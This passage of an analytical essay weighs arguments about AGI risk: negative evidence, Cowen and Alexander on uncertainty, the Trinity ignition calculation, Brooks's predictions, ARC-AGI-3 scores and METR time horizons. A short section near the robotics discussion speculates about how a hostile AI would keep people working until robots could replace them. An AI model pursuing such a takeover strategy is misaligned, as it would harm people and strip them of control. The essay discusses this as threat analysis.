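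Like the ghost argument, the claim that AGI has no limit because nobody has found one treats the lack of a disproof as proof. Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir (2005), in *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?*, show that this kind of argument can be reasonable. Suppose a man organizing a staff picnic says that Smith hasn't said he isn't coming. This is no reason to expect Smith if nobody has replied yet, but if everybody has replied, Smith must have said yes.

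In an experiment with 72 undergraduates, Hahn and her colleagues varied both the argument and the source of information. The students found it fairly convincing that a book was on the shelf because the library catalogue did not indicate otherwise, rating this argument 6.2 out of 10 on average. They gave an average of only 4.0 to the argument that the book was missing because the catalogue did not list it as present. The students' judgments may not be correct, but they show that the students were considering more than the argument's form.

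The failure to find a limit on AGI is only weak evidence that no limit exists, because researchers have had no such machine to test. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that machines can or cannot greatly exceed people at scientific research. Researchers would have had perhaps a 5% chance of discovering a limit near the human level if there was one, and a 1% chance of wrongly announcing one if there was not. Their failure to find a limit then lowers the probability that it exists from 50% to about 49%, which gives little reason to be more afraid.

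### Cowen and Alexander on radical uncertainty

In *There Is No Turning Back on AI* (2023), an essay The Free Press reprinted from his blog, Tyler Cowen argued that nobody can foresee the long-term effects of AI, just as nobody at the beginning of the printing press or the age of fossil fuels had much idea of the changes that would follow. He responded to people who predict a high risk of extinction with "radical agnosticism", the view that every specific scenario is unlikely. He concluded that society should go ahead with AI.

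Scott Alexander replied within days in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He used "Safe Uncertainty Fallacy" to mean the inference from "we have no idea what will happen" to "it will be fine". He thought Cowen had not explained how the first leads to the second, so he tried three explanations himself and rejected them all.

Perhaps Cowen was relying on a base rate, meaning how often similar things have led to disaster. Alexander imagines astronomers spotting an alien starship a hundred miles long heading for Earth. No such ship has ever killed humanity, but that isn't reassuring, because none has ever come. For AI, someone might count a hundred major inventions since the beginning of agriculture, none of which killed everyone. Alexander counters with about a dozen cases in which a more intelligent human species replaced its predecessor. The inventions give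 a base rate near zero, while the species replacements give one near 100%. Alexander says that choosing between them requires an argument, which Cowen had not supplied.

Neither record is very good evidence. New species evolved from older populations over many generations, so nobody created them as engineers would create an AGI. Fossils also rarely show why the older species died out. The record of inventions has the same defect as Eddington's net. If an invention had killed everybody, nobody would be left to count it, so any list people can make will include no such invention, however dangerous inventions are.

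Alexander also considers the idea that extinction is only one of many possible outcomes. Counting the outcomes doesn't show how likely extinction is, because they are not equally likely or equally specific. The aliens might be scientists, missionaries, or traders who want uranium, or the ship might be empty. Someone who listed a hundred possibilities and gave each the same chance would put the probability that the aliens kill everyone at only 1%, and could lower the estimate further just by adding to the list.

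The remaining explanation is that a claim without proof has a probability of zero. Alexander compares this to the start of the Covid pandemic. By his account, doctors said there was no evidence that the virus could spread between people, but nobody had done the studies that would have found it, so *a* in Bayes' rule was close to zero.

Alexander then adds his own claim that someone totally uncertain about a statement should give it a probability of 50%. His example is "are bloxors greeblic?". The rule is sensible for meaningless words, because the reader has no more reason to think that bloxors are greeblic than that they aren't. It doesn't work for claims about AI. Suppose AI might kill everyone, rule over the survivors or stay under human control. Someone totally uncertain would then give each outcome 50%, for a total of 150%.

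Dividing the probability equally among the outcomes avoids that, but then the answer depends on how the outcomes are listed. Extinction has a probability of one half if the list is "extinction" and "no extinction", and one third on the list of three. If someone divides human control into four kinds, such as democratic and military, the probability of extinction falls to one sixth. The 50% rule applies the same method of counting scenarios that Alexander rejected for the starship to a list of two.

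Predicting when AGI will arrive raises a similar problem. Suppose someone knows only that AGI will take between 10 and 100 years. If he treats every number of years in that range as equally likely, the chance that it takes no more than 20 is 10/90, or about 11%. But he could describe the same range as steady progress of between 1% and 10% of the way to AGI each year. Arrival within 20 years then requires a speed of at least 5% a year, and if he treats every speed as equally likely, the chance of that is 5/9, or about 56%. Ignorance alone gives him no reason to prefer either description.

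So Alexander is right that anyone who calls the danger negligible needs a reason, but anyone who calls it 50% needs one too. His own estimate is 33%. He says he has thought about the question a lot, but his reply to Cowen does not explain how he reached that figure.

Cowen's case is better than the fallacy Alexander names. He does not say that all will be well, and he supports work on making AI safe, some of which he has funded through his grant program, Emergent Ventures. He also answers the objection that nobody would board a plane without knowing whether it could land. In his view, a long period of American dominance and slow technological change is ending anyway, so people will face radical uncertainty with or without AI, and AI might help them with other dangers. Alexander does not discuss this argument in his reply.

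Cowen also warns that destruction is easier to describe than a complicated future that holds together, so the longer people reason about AI, the more pessimistic they become. If people would invent persuasive stories of disaster whether or not AI was dangerous, then *a* and *b* are nearly equal, and the existence of such stories is hardly evidence. This removes one reason for fear but doesn't show that the danger is small. The total danger can be large even if every specific scenario is unlikely, since a hundred mutually exclusive scenarios with a 0.2% chance each add up to 20%.

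Cowen is less agnostic than he claims, because he predicts that the good from AI will considerably outweigh the bad. He also dismisses arguments on the grounds that long-term forecasting is difficult, though those arguments may concern something simpler. One reply in the LessWrong discussion around *Response to Tyler Cowen's "Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history"* is that engineers can tell in advance that a certain nuclear plant design might melt down, even though nobody can predict what nuclear power will do to society.

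### Rutherford's moonshine and the missing fire alarm

Nuclear power is also the best-known case of an expert dismissing a technology too soon. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told the British Association's meeting in Leicester that people who hoped to get power from atoms were talking moonshine. A report of the speech annoyed Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist then living in London. By his own account, he soon thought of the nuclear chain reaction while crossing a street. If an atom that absorbed one neutron released two, those could release four, and so on. Szilard applied for a patent in 1934, and Enrico Fermi's team ran the first nuclear reactor in December 1942.

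Rutherford's claim may have been narrower than the popular story suggests. One version of his remarks limits it to "the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge". The Ashburton Guardian's *Splitting the Atom* (1933), a short agency report in a New Zealand newspaper, omits this qualification and reports him as saying that experiments had proved the hopes to be moonshine. In a recollection on Web of Stories, an acquaintance of Szilard says Rutherford spent more than twenty minutes arguing that it would never happen.

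Backreaction's *Advent calendar 23* (2011), a post on a physics blog, defends Rutherford by arguing that he was discussing a particular method. John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton had recently split atoms with a beam of protons, but nuclei repel protons, so most of them miss. Getting power that way would be about as efficient as making antimatter at a particle accelerator and burning it in an engine. The historian John Jenkin goes further and suggests that Rutherford didn't really believe his own dismissal, since he privately advised the British government to keep an eye on the subject. The story of the street also rests largely on Szilard's later memories.

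Rutherford was right if he meant only the proton beam, and his experiments were good evidence for that claim. They could not support a claim about atomic power in general, if that was what he meant. Neutrons have no charge, so nuclei don't repel them, and failures with protons could not show whether a neutron could start a chain reaction.

When Szilard conceived of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933, he didn't have the evidence either. He knew of no element that would sustain one, and beryllium, which he thought promising, doesn't. Physicists didn't discover that uranium nuclei split until the end of 1938. It was reasonable to doubt his idea in 1933, but not to rule it out.

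Eliezer Yudkowsky published "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence" in October 2017, the same month as Brooks's magazine essay. He argued that other people's sense that AGI is far away is not much evidence that it is, because even the people building a technology can be badly wrong shortly before they succeed. His examples were Fermi, who in 1939 put the chance of a chain reaction in uranium at only about 10%, and Wilbur Wright, who said in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years and flew two years later.

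The title of Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence" alludes to an experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who let smoke into a room where people were filling in forms. Among people who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with only 10% of those who sat with two actors who ignored it. Yudkowsky thinks a fire alarm works partly by making it socially acceptable to leave. He predicted that no event before AGI would make it socially acceptable to worry about AI in the same way, because there would always be experts saying AGI was decades away.

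He had also asked a panel of AI experts to name the least impressive thing they were very confident nobody could do within two years. After a silence, two of them gave hesitant answers. The experts had been much more confident that AGI was far off, but a forecast of decades should rest partly on knowing what will remain impossible for the next two years.

Yudkowsky is in effect arguing that *a* is low, which would mean, as he concludes, that a lack of agreed warning signs is not very reassuring. But a low *a* leaves the probability roughly where it was before, so the absence of an alarm is not evidence of a fire either. His examples also all come from technologies that worked. In 1989 two chemists announced that they had achieved nuclear fusion in a jar at room temperature. Many laboratories repeated the experiment, and most found nothing. They would probably have detected fusion if it had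 been happening, so their failure to find it was strong evidence for the sceptics, who were right.

### Nanomachines that never came

Self-replicating nanomachines are a harder case. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer K. Eric Drexler warned that tiny machines able to copy themselves might spread out of control and destroy all life. In 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy brought the idea to a large audience in *Wired* and called for people to give up dangerous research in nanotechnology, genetics and robotics. Forty years after Drexler's book, nobody has built such a machine.

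Anyone who expected these machines by now was wrong. But their absence doesn't show that they are impossible, because few people have tried to make them. In 2004 the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering reported that they had found no evidence in the scientific literature that such machines were possible, and no interest in developing them among mainstream scientists or companies. Drexler himself argued the same year that manufacturers didn't need machines that could copy themselves on their own.

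Suppose someone in 1986 put the chance that the machines would be feasible by 2026 at 30%. If a serious effort had a 90% chance of producing one if they were feasible, its failure would lower this estimate to about 4%. If hardly anybody was trying and the chance of producing one was only 20%, the estimate would fall to about 26%. The best reasons for doubting the machines are therefore the specific chemical objections that titotal and others have raised, rather than the forty years without one.

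AGI differs in that well-funded companies are trying to build it. If they keep trying for decades and make no progress, their failure will be much stronger evidence than the absence of nanomachines is now.

### Calculating whether the air would burn

During the Second World War, physicists investigated a possible danger of the atomic bomb before anyone had tested one, without waiting for signs of it. Edward Teller, who was working on the American bomb, suggested that the heat of the explosion might make nuclei in the air fuse, releasing energy that would heat more air and might spread the reaction around the world. According to Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Teller took his calculations to other physicists, including Hans Bethe, who headed the project's theoretical division and was an authority on fusion.

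The Manhattan Project's scientists became convinced that an atomic bomb would not ignite the atmosphere, and they tested the first one in New Mexico in July 1945. By then they joked about the possibility, and Fermi offered bets on whether the bomb would destroy the world or only the state. Even so, when James Conant, one of the project's leaders, saw the size and duration of the flash, he first thought that the air had caught fire.

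Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote up the calculation in 1946. They looked mainly at nitrogen, which makes up most of the air. Colliding nitrogen nuclei can fuse and release energy, but hot gas also loses energy as radiation, so the reaction can spread only if the gains exceed the losses. Where they lacked measurements, they chose values that made ignition easier, and they still found that the losses were larger. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes their conclusion that no chain reaction was likely "whatever the temperature to which a section of the atmosphere may be heated". Reaching the dangerous temperatures would have taken a bomb of more than 1,000 cubic meters.

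The result was less reassuring than the summary suggests. At the worst temperature, the losses were only about 1.6 times the gains, and the three physicists called the shrinking margin disquieting. They recommended further work because the argument was complicated and lacked satisfactory experimental support.

Experts at the same laboratory got another calculation badly wrong. In 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, that its designers expected to explode with the force of about 6 million tons of TNT. The actual force was 15 million tons because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would add almost nothing to the explosion. The philosopher Toby Ord compares the two calculations in *The Precipice* (2020) and concludes that the one about the atmosphere, though correct, was not reliable enough to stake humanity's future on.

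Still, the physicists put a limit on what an untested device could do, something Brooks says his opponents cannot do. They could do this because they feared a specific process, the fusion of nuclei in the air, which could continue only if one measurable quantity exceeded another. The laws governing both quantities were already known from other experiments. The answer covered every temperature, so it also held for bombs that nobody had designed.

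An equivalent for AGI would need a threshold that a machine would have to cross to do harm, and a reason why no machine could cross it. There are a few results of this kind. If two people share a random secret key as long as their message and use it only once, nobody who intercepts the encrypted message can work out what it says, not even a superintelligence. But a superintelligence could still trick one of them into revealing the message, and no theorem rules that out. Physicists could check, one by one, the ways that physics allows nitrogen to burn, but a machine with a goal could look for a method that nobody had checked.

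Rapid self-improvement looks more like the burning atmosphere. Suppose a system improves itself by 10 points on some ability scale, and each later round of improvement is half as large as the one before. The gains are 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, and they never add up to more than 20, however long the process continues. If each round is larger than the last, the process keeps accelerating until something else stops it. The ratio between rounds therefore matters as the ratio of losses to gains did for nitrogen. But researchers have no agreed scale on which to measure it and no law for how it changes as a system improves. They can measure it in existing systems, but a ratio below one in those systems would not show that it stays below one in a more capable system. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller, by contrast, could calculate what would happen at temperatures that nobody had yet produced.

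## Common sense and general competence since 2017

In 2017, Brooks wrote that he saw no sign of AGI and that research on it mostly seemed stuck on the same problems of reasoning and common sense that AI had struggled with for at least fifty years. Common sense means the everyday knowledge of objects, people and causes that people use without being explicitly taught it, such as the knowledge that a wet dog will make the sofa wet. Anyone can test Brooks's claim by giving existing systems such problems, whereas claims about an unbuilt machine are hard to check.

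### Writing common sense down

Brooks was right about the history. In "Programs with Common Sense" (1959), the computer scientist John McCarthy proposed a program that would store facts as sentences in formal logic and deduce from them what to do. In his example, a man sitting at his desk at home wants to go to the airport. Given the facts that his car is also at home and some general facts about walking and driving, the program should conclude that he needs to walk to the car and drive to the airport.

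A decade later McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described what became known as the frame problem. Walking to the car changes where the man is, but it doesn't change the color of the car or the location of the airport. Nobody needs to tell a person this, but a program that reasons only by logic can't assume it. If there are 100 possible actions and 1,000 facts, and each action leaves most of the facts unchanged, a programmer might have to write nearly 100,000 statements about what doesn't change. Logicians eventually found much shorter ways to express this, but somebody still had to supply the facts.

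In 1984 Douglas Lenat began Cyc, a project to give computers everyday knowledge by employing people to enter it by hand. By the time he died in 2023, Cyc contained tens of millions of facts and rules. Companies used it, but it never gave a machine the general common sense of a child.

In 2010 Hector Levesque proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge, a simple test named after an example in Terry Winograd's 1972 doctoral thesis. One item reads "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it is too large", and the machine has to say what is too large. The answer is the trophy, but it becomes the suitcase if "large" is changed to "small". The examiner picks one version at random, so a crude rule such as choosing the nearer noun is right only half the time. To do better, a machine apparently has to know that big things don't fit into small ones.

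In 2016 six systems entered a contest that began with sixty ambiguous pronouns from published writing. The best system scored 58%, and the others did no better than chance. By November 2019 a system had scored 90.1% on the standard set of 273 Winograd sentences, close to what people score. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) is a firsthand account of this progress. Ernest Davis wrote most of the sentences, and Vid Kocijan built the first system that did much better than chance. Brooks was therefore right about the state of AI in 2017, but about two years later a system passed the best-known test of what he was describing.

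Kocijan and his co-authors don't think the winning systems had acquired common sense. In 37 of the 273 sentences, familiar word pairings reveal the answer. If a tree has crashed through a roof and the owner has to get "it" repaired, "it" is probably the roof, because people rarely write about repairing trees. The systems had also learned from huge amounts of text, which may have given them some of the knowledge the test was supposed to probe. When another team corrected for such problems, the scores dropped significantly. Systems that chose the right noun also often could not pick the right explanation.

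The word pairings can explain only a little of the improvement. A system that got all 37 of those sentences right and guessed at the other 236 would score about 57%, not 90%. The point about explanations is also out of date, because chatbots now explain the trophy sentence without difficulty. But hundreds of articles discuss that sentence, and a model may well have learned the explanation from one of them.

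A sceptic who discards every test as soon as a machine passes it makes his claim impossible to refute, and Brooks accuses the other side of doing the same. Kocijan and colleagues have a partial defence, because others had raised the objection long before any machine passed. In 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter warned Davis by email that engineers would find clever tricks for this one kind of sentence without solving the problem of understanding. But the creators of the challenge admit that they had expected a system with this knowledge to know much more as well. A sceptic is more convincing if he says in advance what a machine would have to do, as Brooks did twice.

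### Frisbees and a page of code

The image-labeling systems of 2017 could caption a photograph "people playing Frisbee in a park". Brooks pointed out that a person who could do that could also say what shape a Frisbee is, roughly how far people can throw one, whether a person can eat it, about how many people play at once, whether a three-month-old can play, and whether today's weather is suitable. The labeling systems could answer none of these questions, since they could only label more pictures. In his view, they had no concept of a person and no knowledge that parks are usually outdoors.

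Chatbots that accept pictures came into wide use in 2023 and routinely answer questions like these. Five of the six don't depend on the photograph. For the one about today's weather, a chatbot needs to know where the user is and look up a forecast, as a person indoors might. Brooks's essay has been online since 2017, so a model may have seen his exact questions in training, and a fair test would use new ones about a different picture. But users ask chatbots new questions of this kind every day. The models still make mistakes, but Brooks's claim that the systems had no chance at all is no longer true.

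Brooks's other test was whether an AI program could understand a one-page computer program as well as a student could after one month of a first programming class. He wrote that no existing program could, in reply to people who expected AI to start rewriting its own code. After a month, a student can usually say what a short program prints, explain what it is for and find a simple mistake. Coding assistants built on language models do all three with programs much longer than a page.

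Brooks has largely accepted this. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) says that coding assistants have made real progress, though in a narrow field. He contrasts them with his first experience of ChatGPT, which gave him detailed instructions for using functions that did not exist. He still holds that a language model learns which word is likely to come next, not facts about the world, so it produces something that sounds like an answer. This view explains the invented functions well, but it explains less well why the assistants now so often produce programs that run, since sounding right is not enough to make a program run.

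Teachers judge whether a student understands a program by the student's answers, and by whether the student can cope with a program that nobody explained in class. We can judge the assistants the same way, even though someone might reply that they give correct answers without understanding the program.

Brooks calls this general mistake confusing performance with competence. If a stranger in a foreign city gives us clear directions, we assume he can also tell us how to pay on the bus. With people we are usually right, because almost anyone who knows one knows the other. A machine may have only the skill it has just displayed, which is a good reason to check related skills before relying on them, but not to assume they are missing. Competence also has to show up in performance somewhere, so the best evidence for it is success on a wide range of tasks the machine has not practiced.

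### Games without instructions

In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that the AI researcher François Chollet co-founded, released a benchmark of such tasks, meaning a fixed set used to score and compare AI systems. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes simple video games on a grid of 64 by 64 colored cells. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, only basic elements such as objects that move, collide and block one another. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The player has to experiment, work out what counts as winning and plan how to get there. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

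In his 2017 essay Brooks complained that machine learning needed special preparation for every new kind of problem. He added that a good human player can cope with a small change in the rules, but Deep Blue and AlphaGo, the programs that beat the world's best at chess and Go, could not. In ARC-AGI-3 all the rules are new. Luck doesn't help much, because the designers checked that a million random moves would not complete any level after the introductory one.

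The score depends on how many moves a system needs. If people need *h* moves to complete a level and the system needs *a*, it earns

level score = (*h* / *a*)²,

with a small bonus for beating the human figure. A system that takes 100 moves where people take 10 therefore gets 1% for the level. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels they carry weights of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which add up to 15. A system that matched people on the first three levels and then got stuck would score 6/15, or 40%, for that game. If it needed twice as many moves as people on those three levels, it would score only 10%.

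Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score at the release, 0.50%. Google's best model scored 0.40%, OpenAI's 0.20% and xAI's 0.10%. A system could score 0.50% without winning any game, by finishing only the introductory level of each one in nearly four times as many moves as people need.

*ARC-AGI-3* reports that people can solve 100% of its games. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept a game if at least two of them finished it. This means that every game can be solved by some people, but an ordinary person would probably not solve them all. The human baseline for the number of moves comes only from people who completed the level, so it is a fairly demanding standard.

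Scores rose quickly after that. On July 24 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16%, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). In September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which scored 62.7% or 99.9% depending on the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the two arrangements. With the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, the model can carry forward only the notes it saves. With the Provider Adapter, it can also use features its maker designed. Astra's features preserve its hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condense the record when it gets too long.

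OpenAI had complained about the standard setup in July. It could not understand why GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had solved an old mathematics problem, did so badly at these games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that retaining the model's reasoning and condensing long records tripled its scores. With both settings enabled, Sol finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

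Critics thought the higher number was misleading. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including one of TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. It also notes that Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter even with reasoning effort set to none, far more than it scored with the Standard harness and maximum effort.

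The criticism of the comparison is right, but the headline goes too far. With the same Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%, and only the model had changed. Even if OpenAI's two settings tripled Sol's score, it would reach only about 23%, far below 99.9%. As ARC Prize describes it, the Provider Adapter gives the model no instructions on how to play. Human players also remember their own reasoning between moves, so the adapter makes the comparison with people fairer in that respect. The Standard harness is better for comparing different companies' models.

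Some harnesses do supply the competence themselves. Before the release, ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games, then tested the harnesses on games the researchers had not seen. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a variant of one game with a harness from Duke University and 0.0% without it. On another game, it scored 0.0% either way. Inferring general competence from the 97.1% alone would be the mistake that Brooks described.

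### What ARC Prize concludes

ARC Prize regards Astra's results as a major advance. With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of the levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize found that once the best models have grasped how a game works, they generally play it about as efficiently as people. It had expected even a machine that solved the games to need far more exploring than people do. Astra also invented a compact notation for recording where things were and the sequence of moves to make.

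In another trial with a more advanced harness, Astra could write and run its own programs. For a maze game with guards, it wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat, predict where the patrols would go, and check those predictions against what happened. Few students could do this after a month of programming. ARC Prize warns that this trial isn't comparable with the human tests, because the people had neither a computer to program nor scratch paper.

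Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as saying that people may one day look back and decide AGI arrived at about this time, perhaps with this model. ARC Prize does not agree that Astra's results establish this. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can, and had warned at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove AGI. Unlike most of life, the games have fixed rules and definite endings. The same move in the same position always has the same result, which is not true of work such as nursing or sales.

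Astra may also have practiced on similar games. ARC Prize believes that leading models had, by accident or design, trained on material very like its two earlier benchmarks. While solving one of those puzzles, Google's Gemini 3 correctly translated the number 3 as green and 6 as magenta, though nobody had told it which numbers stood for which colors. For ARC-AGI-3, the designers therefore made the private games used for scoring harder than the public ones and unlike them. That makes practice less useful, but a company could still train a model on thousands of invented games, and outsiders can't inspect Astra's training data. If Astra did learn from such games, its results would show a narrower ability than ARC Prize hopes, though still far more than Brooks found in 2017. AlphaGo could not have learned a new game in a few dozen moves, however many other games it had practiced.

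Astra was also expensive. Its 62.7% score cost $26,098 for the 55 games in the set, or about $475 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 for each game they tried, plus $5 for each one they finished. Brooks made a similar comparison in his 2017 essay, writing that the Go champion Lee Sedol ran on 12 ounces of coffee while AlphaGo needed an array of machines and a team of more than 100 scientists. Astra, however, did not need a team of scientists to prepare it for each game.

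Brooks described 2017 accurately, but his description was a poor guide to the next few years. He had treated AGI research and machine learning as separate, and called only AGI research stuck. The progress that followed came from machine learning, mostly from training networks to predict text, a method nobody had adopted in order to give machines common sense.

On January 1, 2018, Brooks predicted that the next big thing in AI after deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and that somebody had already published papers about it. In his scorecard he counts the arrival of large language models in 2023 as a success, though he admits he had no idea it would be them. This is generous, because by his own account they are deep neural networks with many more layers, so they hardly go beyond deep learning. But his timing was good, and the prediction shows that a person can expect a breakthrough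 without being able to say what it will do.

### Uneven abilities

A machine that learns strange games faster than people may still be bad at other things. Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI by comparison with a well-educated adult. In October 2025 they published scores for AI models on ten abilities, each worth up to 10 points. GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, scored 57 out of 100, compared with 27 for GPT-4 from 2023. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but 7 for solving unfamiliar problems on the spot, 4 for vision and 0 for storing new long-term memories.

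These scores are older than Astra, whose results suggest the 7 would now be higher. But they help explain why Brooks's warning about competence still matters. In people these abilities tend to go together, so someone with full marks in mathematics can probably remember what happened yesterday. A total can also hide a serious gap. A system with 10 points for everything except long-term memory, and a score of zero for that, would total 90 and still be unable to learn a new colleague's name.

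Researchers can also look for gaps by making small changes to a question. In 2024 Marianna Nezhurina and colleagues told language models how many brothers and sisters Alice has, then asked how many sisters her brother has. The answer is one more than Alice has, because Alice is his sister too. Many of the leading models at the time often got it wrong, and their accuracy varied widely when the researchers changed only the numbers. Companies have since replaced those models, so the result is weak evidence about Astra. The method is still good, because someone who understands the question can answer it when the numbers change.

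A power cut in San Francisco on December 20, 2025, tested a different kind of AI, the driverless taxi. When traffic lights go dark there, drivers have to treat the junction as if it had a stop sign on every side, and those who don't know the rule tend to do so anyway. As Brooks recounts, taxis from Waymo, which Google's parent company owns, stopped at many junctions and blocked them. Waymo explained that its cars can treat dark signals as stop signs but sometimes send a request for a person to confirm that it is safe. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and the requests came in faster than the staff could answer them.

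Brooks takes this as evidence that the cars still depend heavily on people. It is weaker evidence that they lack common sense, since Waymo had programmed the rule and chosen to have people check its use. The cars crossed thousands of junctions successfully. But a human driver stuck in a long line of cars at a dark signal would soon have realized that waiting for a green light, or for someone in an office to respond, would not work.

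### Homes, hands and elder care

Brooks's doubts have held up best where machines have to move things. In the 1980s the roboticist Hans Moravec said it was easier to make computers play checkers like an adult than to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. Something like this is still true. Brooks says that three- and four-year-olds can find their way around a cluttered house they have never seen, climb its stairs and open doors with unfamiliar handles. A nine-year-old could do most of what a delivery driver does on foot, if the parcels were light enough.

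In 2018 Brooks predicted that before 2026 no laboratory would demonstrate a robot that could get around almost any American home. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, written in the middle of 2026, Brooks (2026) reports that none had yet done so. He says the "homes" in promotional videos are film sets with wide, clear walkways and no people in them. He had also predicted that before 2028 robots would not be carrying parcels from a van into a house, or helping elderly people with several tasks such as washing and getting out of bed. He now considers both predictions safe because he has seen no convincing demonstration of a robot making such a delivery, and no reliable demonstration of one helping elderly people with even a single task.

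Robots with suction cups have become much better at picking objects out of a jumbled pile, but robots with fingers have improved little. Brooks expects their dexterity to "remain pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036". He thinks developers are training robots mostly on camera images, as if they were characters in a video game, when the hard part is controlling forces. A robot that helps a frail man out of bed has to sense how he is shifting his weight and respond before he falls.

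Humanoid robots have more basic problems too. In his January 2026 review, Brooks wrote that their batteries lasted for minutes, that they could not get up after a fall, and that companies planning to put them in homes intended to have people operate them remotely. One chief executive had nevertheless said that they would be in a tenth of American households by 2030. In December 2025, the *Wall Street Journal* quoted several industry leaders who said that the technology was not ready.

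Brooks knows this field unusually well. He started building humanoid robots in 1992, and a company he co-founded has put 55 million cleaning robots into homes. His current company, Robust.AI, makes wheeled warehouse and factory robots that compete with humanoids for attention and investment, so he also has a commercial interest in the question.

His scoring of his own predictions also needs careful interpretation. A prediction that something will happen "no earlier than" 2028 counts as correct if it happens in 2029, in 2100 or never. Such predictions can show that the optimists were wrong, which was their purpose, but they can't show how far away the robots are. The few with a latest date are riskier, such as his prediction that dexterous robot hands will be generally available by 2040.

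The abilities Carlsmith worries about, such as hacking, persuasion and scientific research, don't require hands, so a robot's clumsiness is no evidence that it lacks them. But clumsiness would limit what a hostile machine could do. Power stations, chip factories and the roads between them depend on manual workers, so a machine that got rid of those workers before it had robots to replace them would soon have no electricity. Until such robots exist, it would have a strong reason to keep people alive and working, though not necessarily to leave them in charge.

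## Whether AI systems act on their own over time

In September 2016, a year before Brooks's essay in MIT Technology Review, the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence published *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*, a report on how AI might change life in a typical North American city by 2030. Its panel of 17 specialists, which included Brooks and Etzioni, found no cause for concern that AI was an imminent threat to humankind. The panel seems to have based this on its view that nobody had developed machines with "self-sustaining long-term goals and intent", or was likely to in the near future.

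Brooks took a similar view in 2017, when he saw no progress towards an independent entity with an ongoing existence. On January 1, 2018, he predicted that an AI system with an ongoing existence at the level of a mouse would arrive no earlier than 2030, and a robot that seemed as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog no earlier than 2048. He did not expect a robot with any real idea of its own existence before 2050. All three predictions were still open when he reviewed them in mid-2026.

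Brooks had made bolder predictions about conversational agents. He thought a laboratory might, from 2023 onward, demonstrate one that kept track of long-term context, and that people would be using such agents in 2025. In January 2026 he wrote that he had been too optimistic.

It is hard to say what would count as a mouse-level existence. Brooks explained only that no day would repeat another, whereas every day was the same for existing AI systems, and said he would need a whole new blog post to explain the rest. A real mouse suggests what to look for. It can work on a nest for days, remember where it found food, learn to avoid a trap, and look for food without being told. The corresponding abilities for an AI system are finishing long tasks, remembering across sessions, retaining what it learns from experience, and keeping aims that nobody gave it for the task at hand. A system can have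 some of these abilities without the others, so each needs its own evidence.

### Long tasks

The best-known evidence about long tasks comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It measures a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes at a stated success rate, where length means how long a skilled person needs. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its researchers pay professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and average the times of those who succeed. They give the model tools, run it six times on each task, and fit a curve that relates its success to the human time. The curve has the form

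chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*),

where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the model's 50% horizon and *k* says how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. If *h* is 4 hours and *k* is 1, the model has an 80% chance on a one-hour task and a 20% chance on a 16-hour task.

Even among tasks as long as its 50% horizon, a model's chance of success can vary widely. OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks close to its horizon, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

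The horizons have grown very quickly:

| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) | 1 hour | 32 to 106 minutes |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (2026) | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

The first four rows come from METR (2026), which put the doubling time at about 89 days since 2024, compared with 196 days since 2019. METR corrected a mistake in its calculations in March 2026, so these values are approximate.

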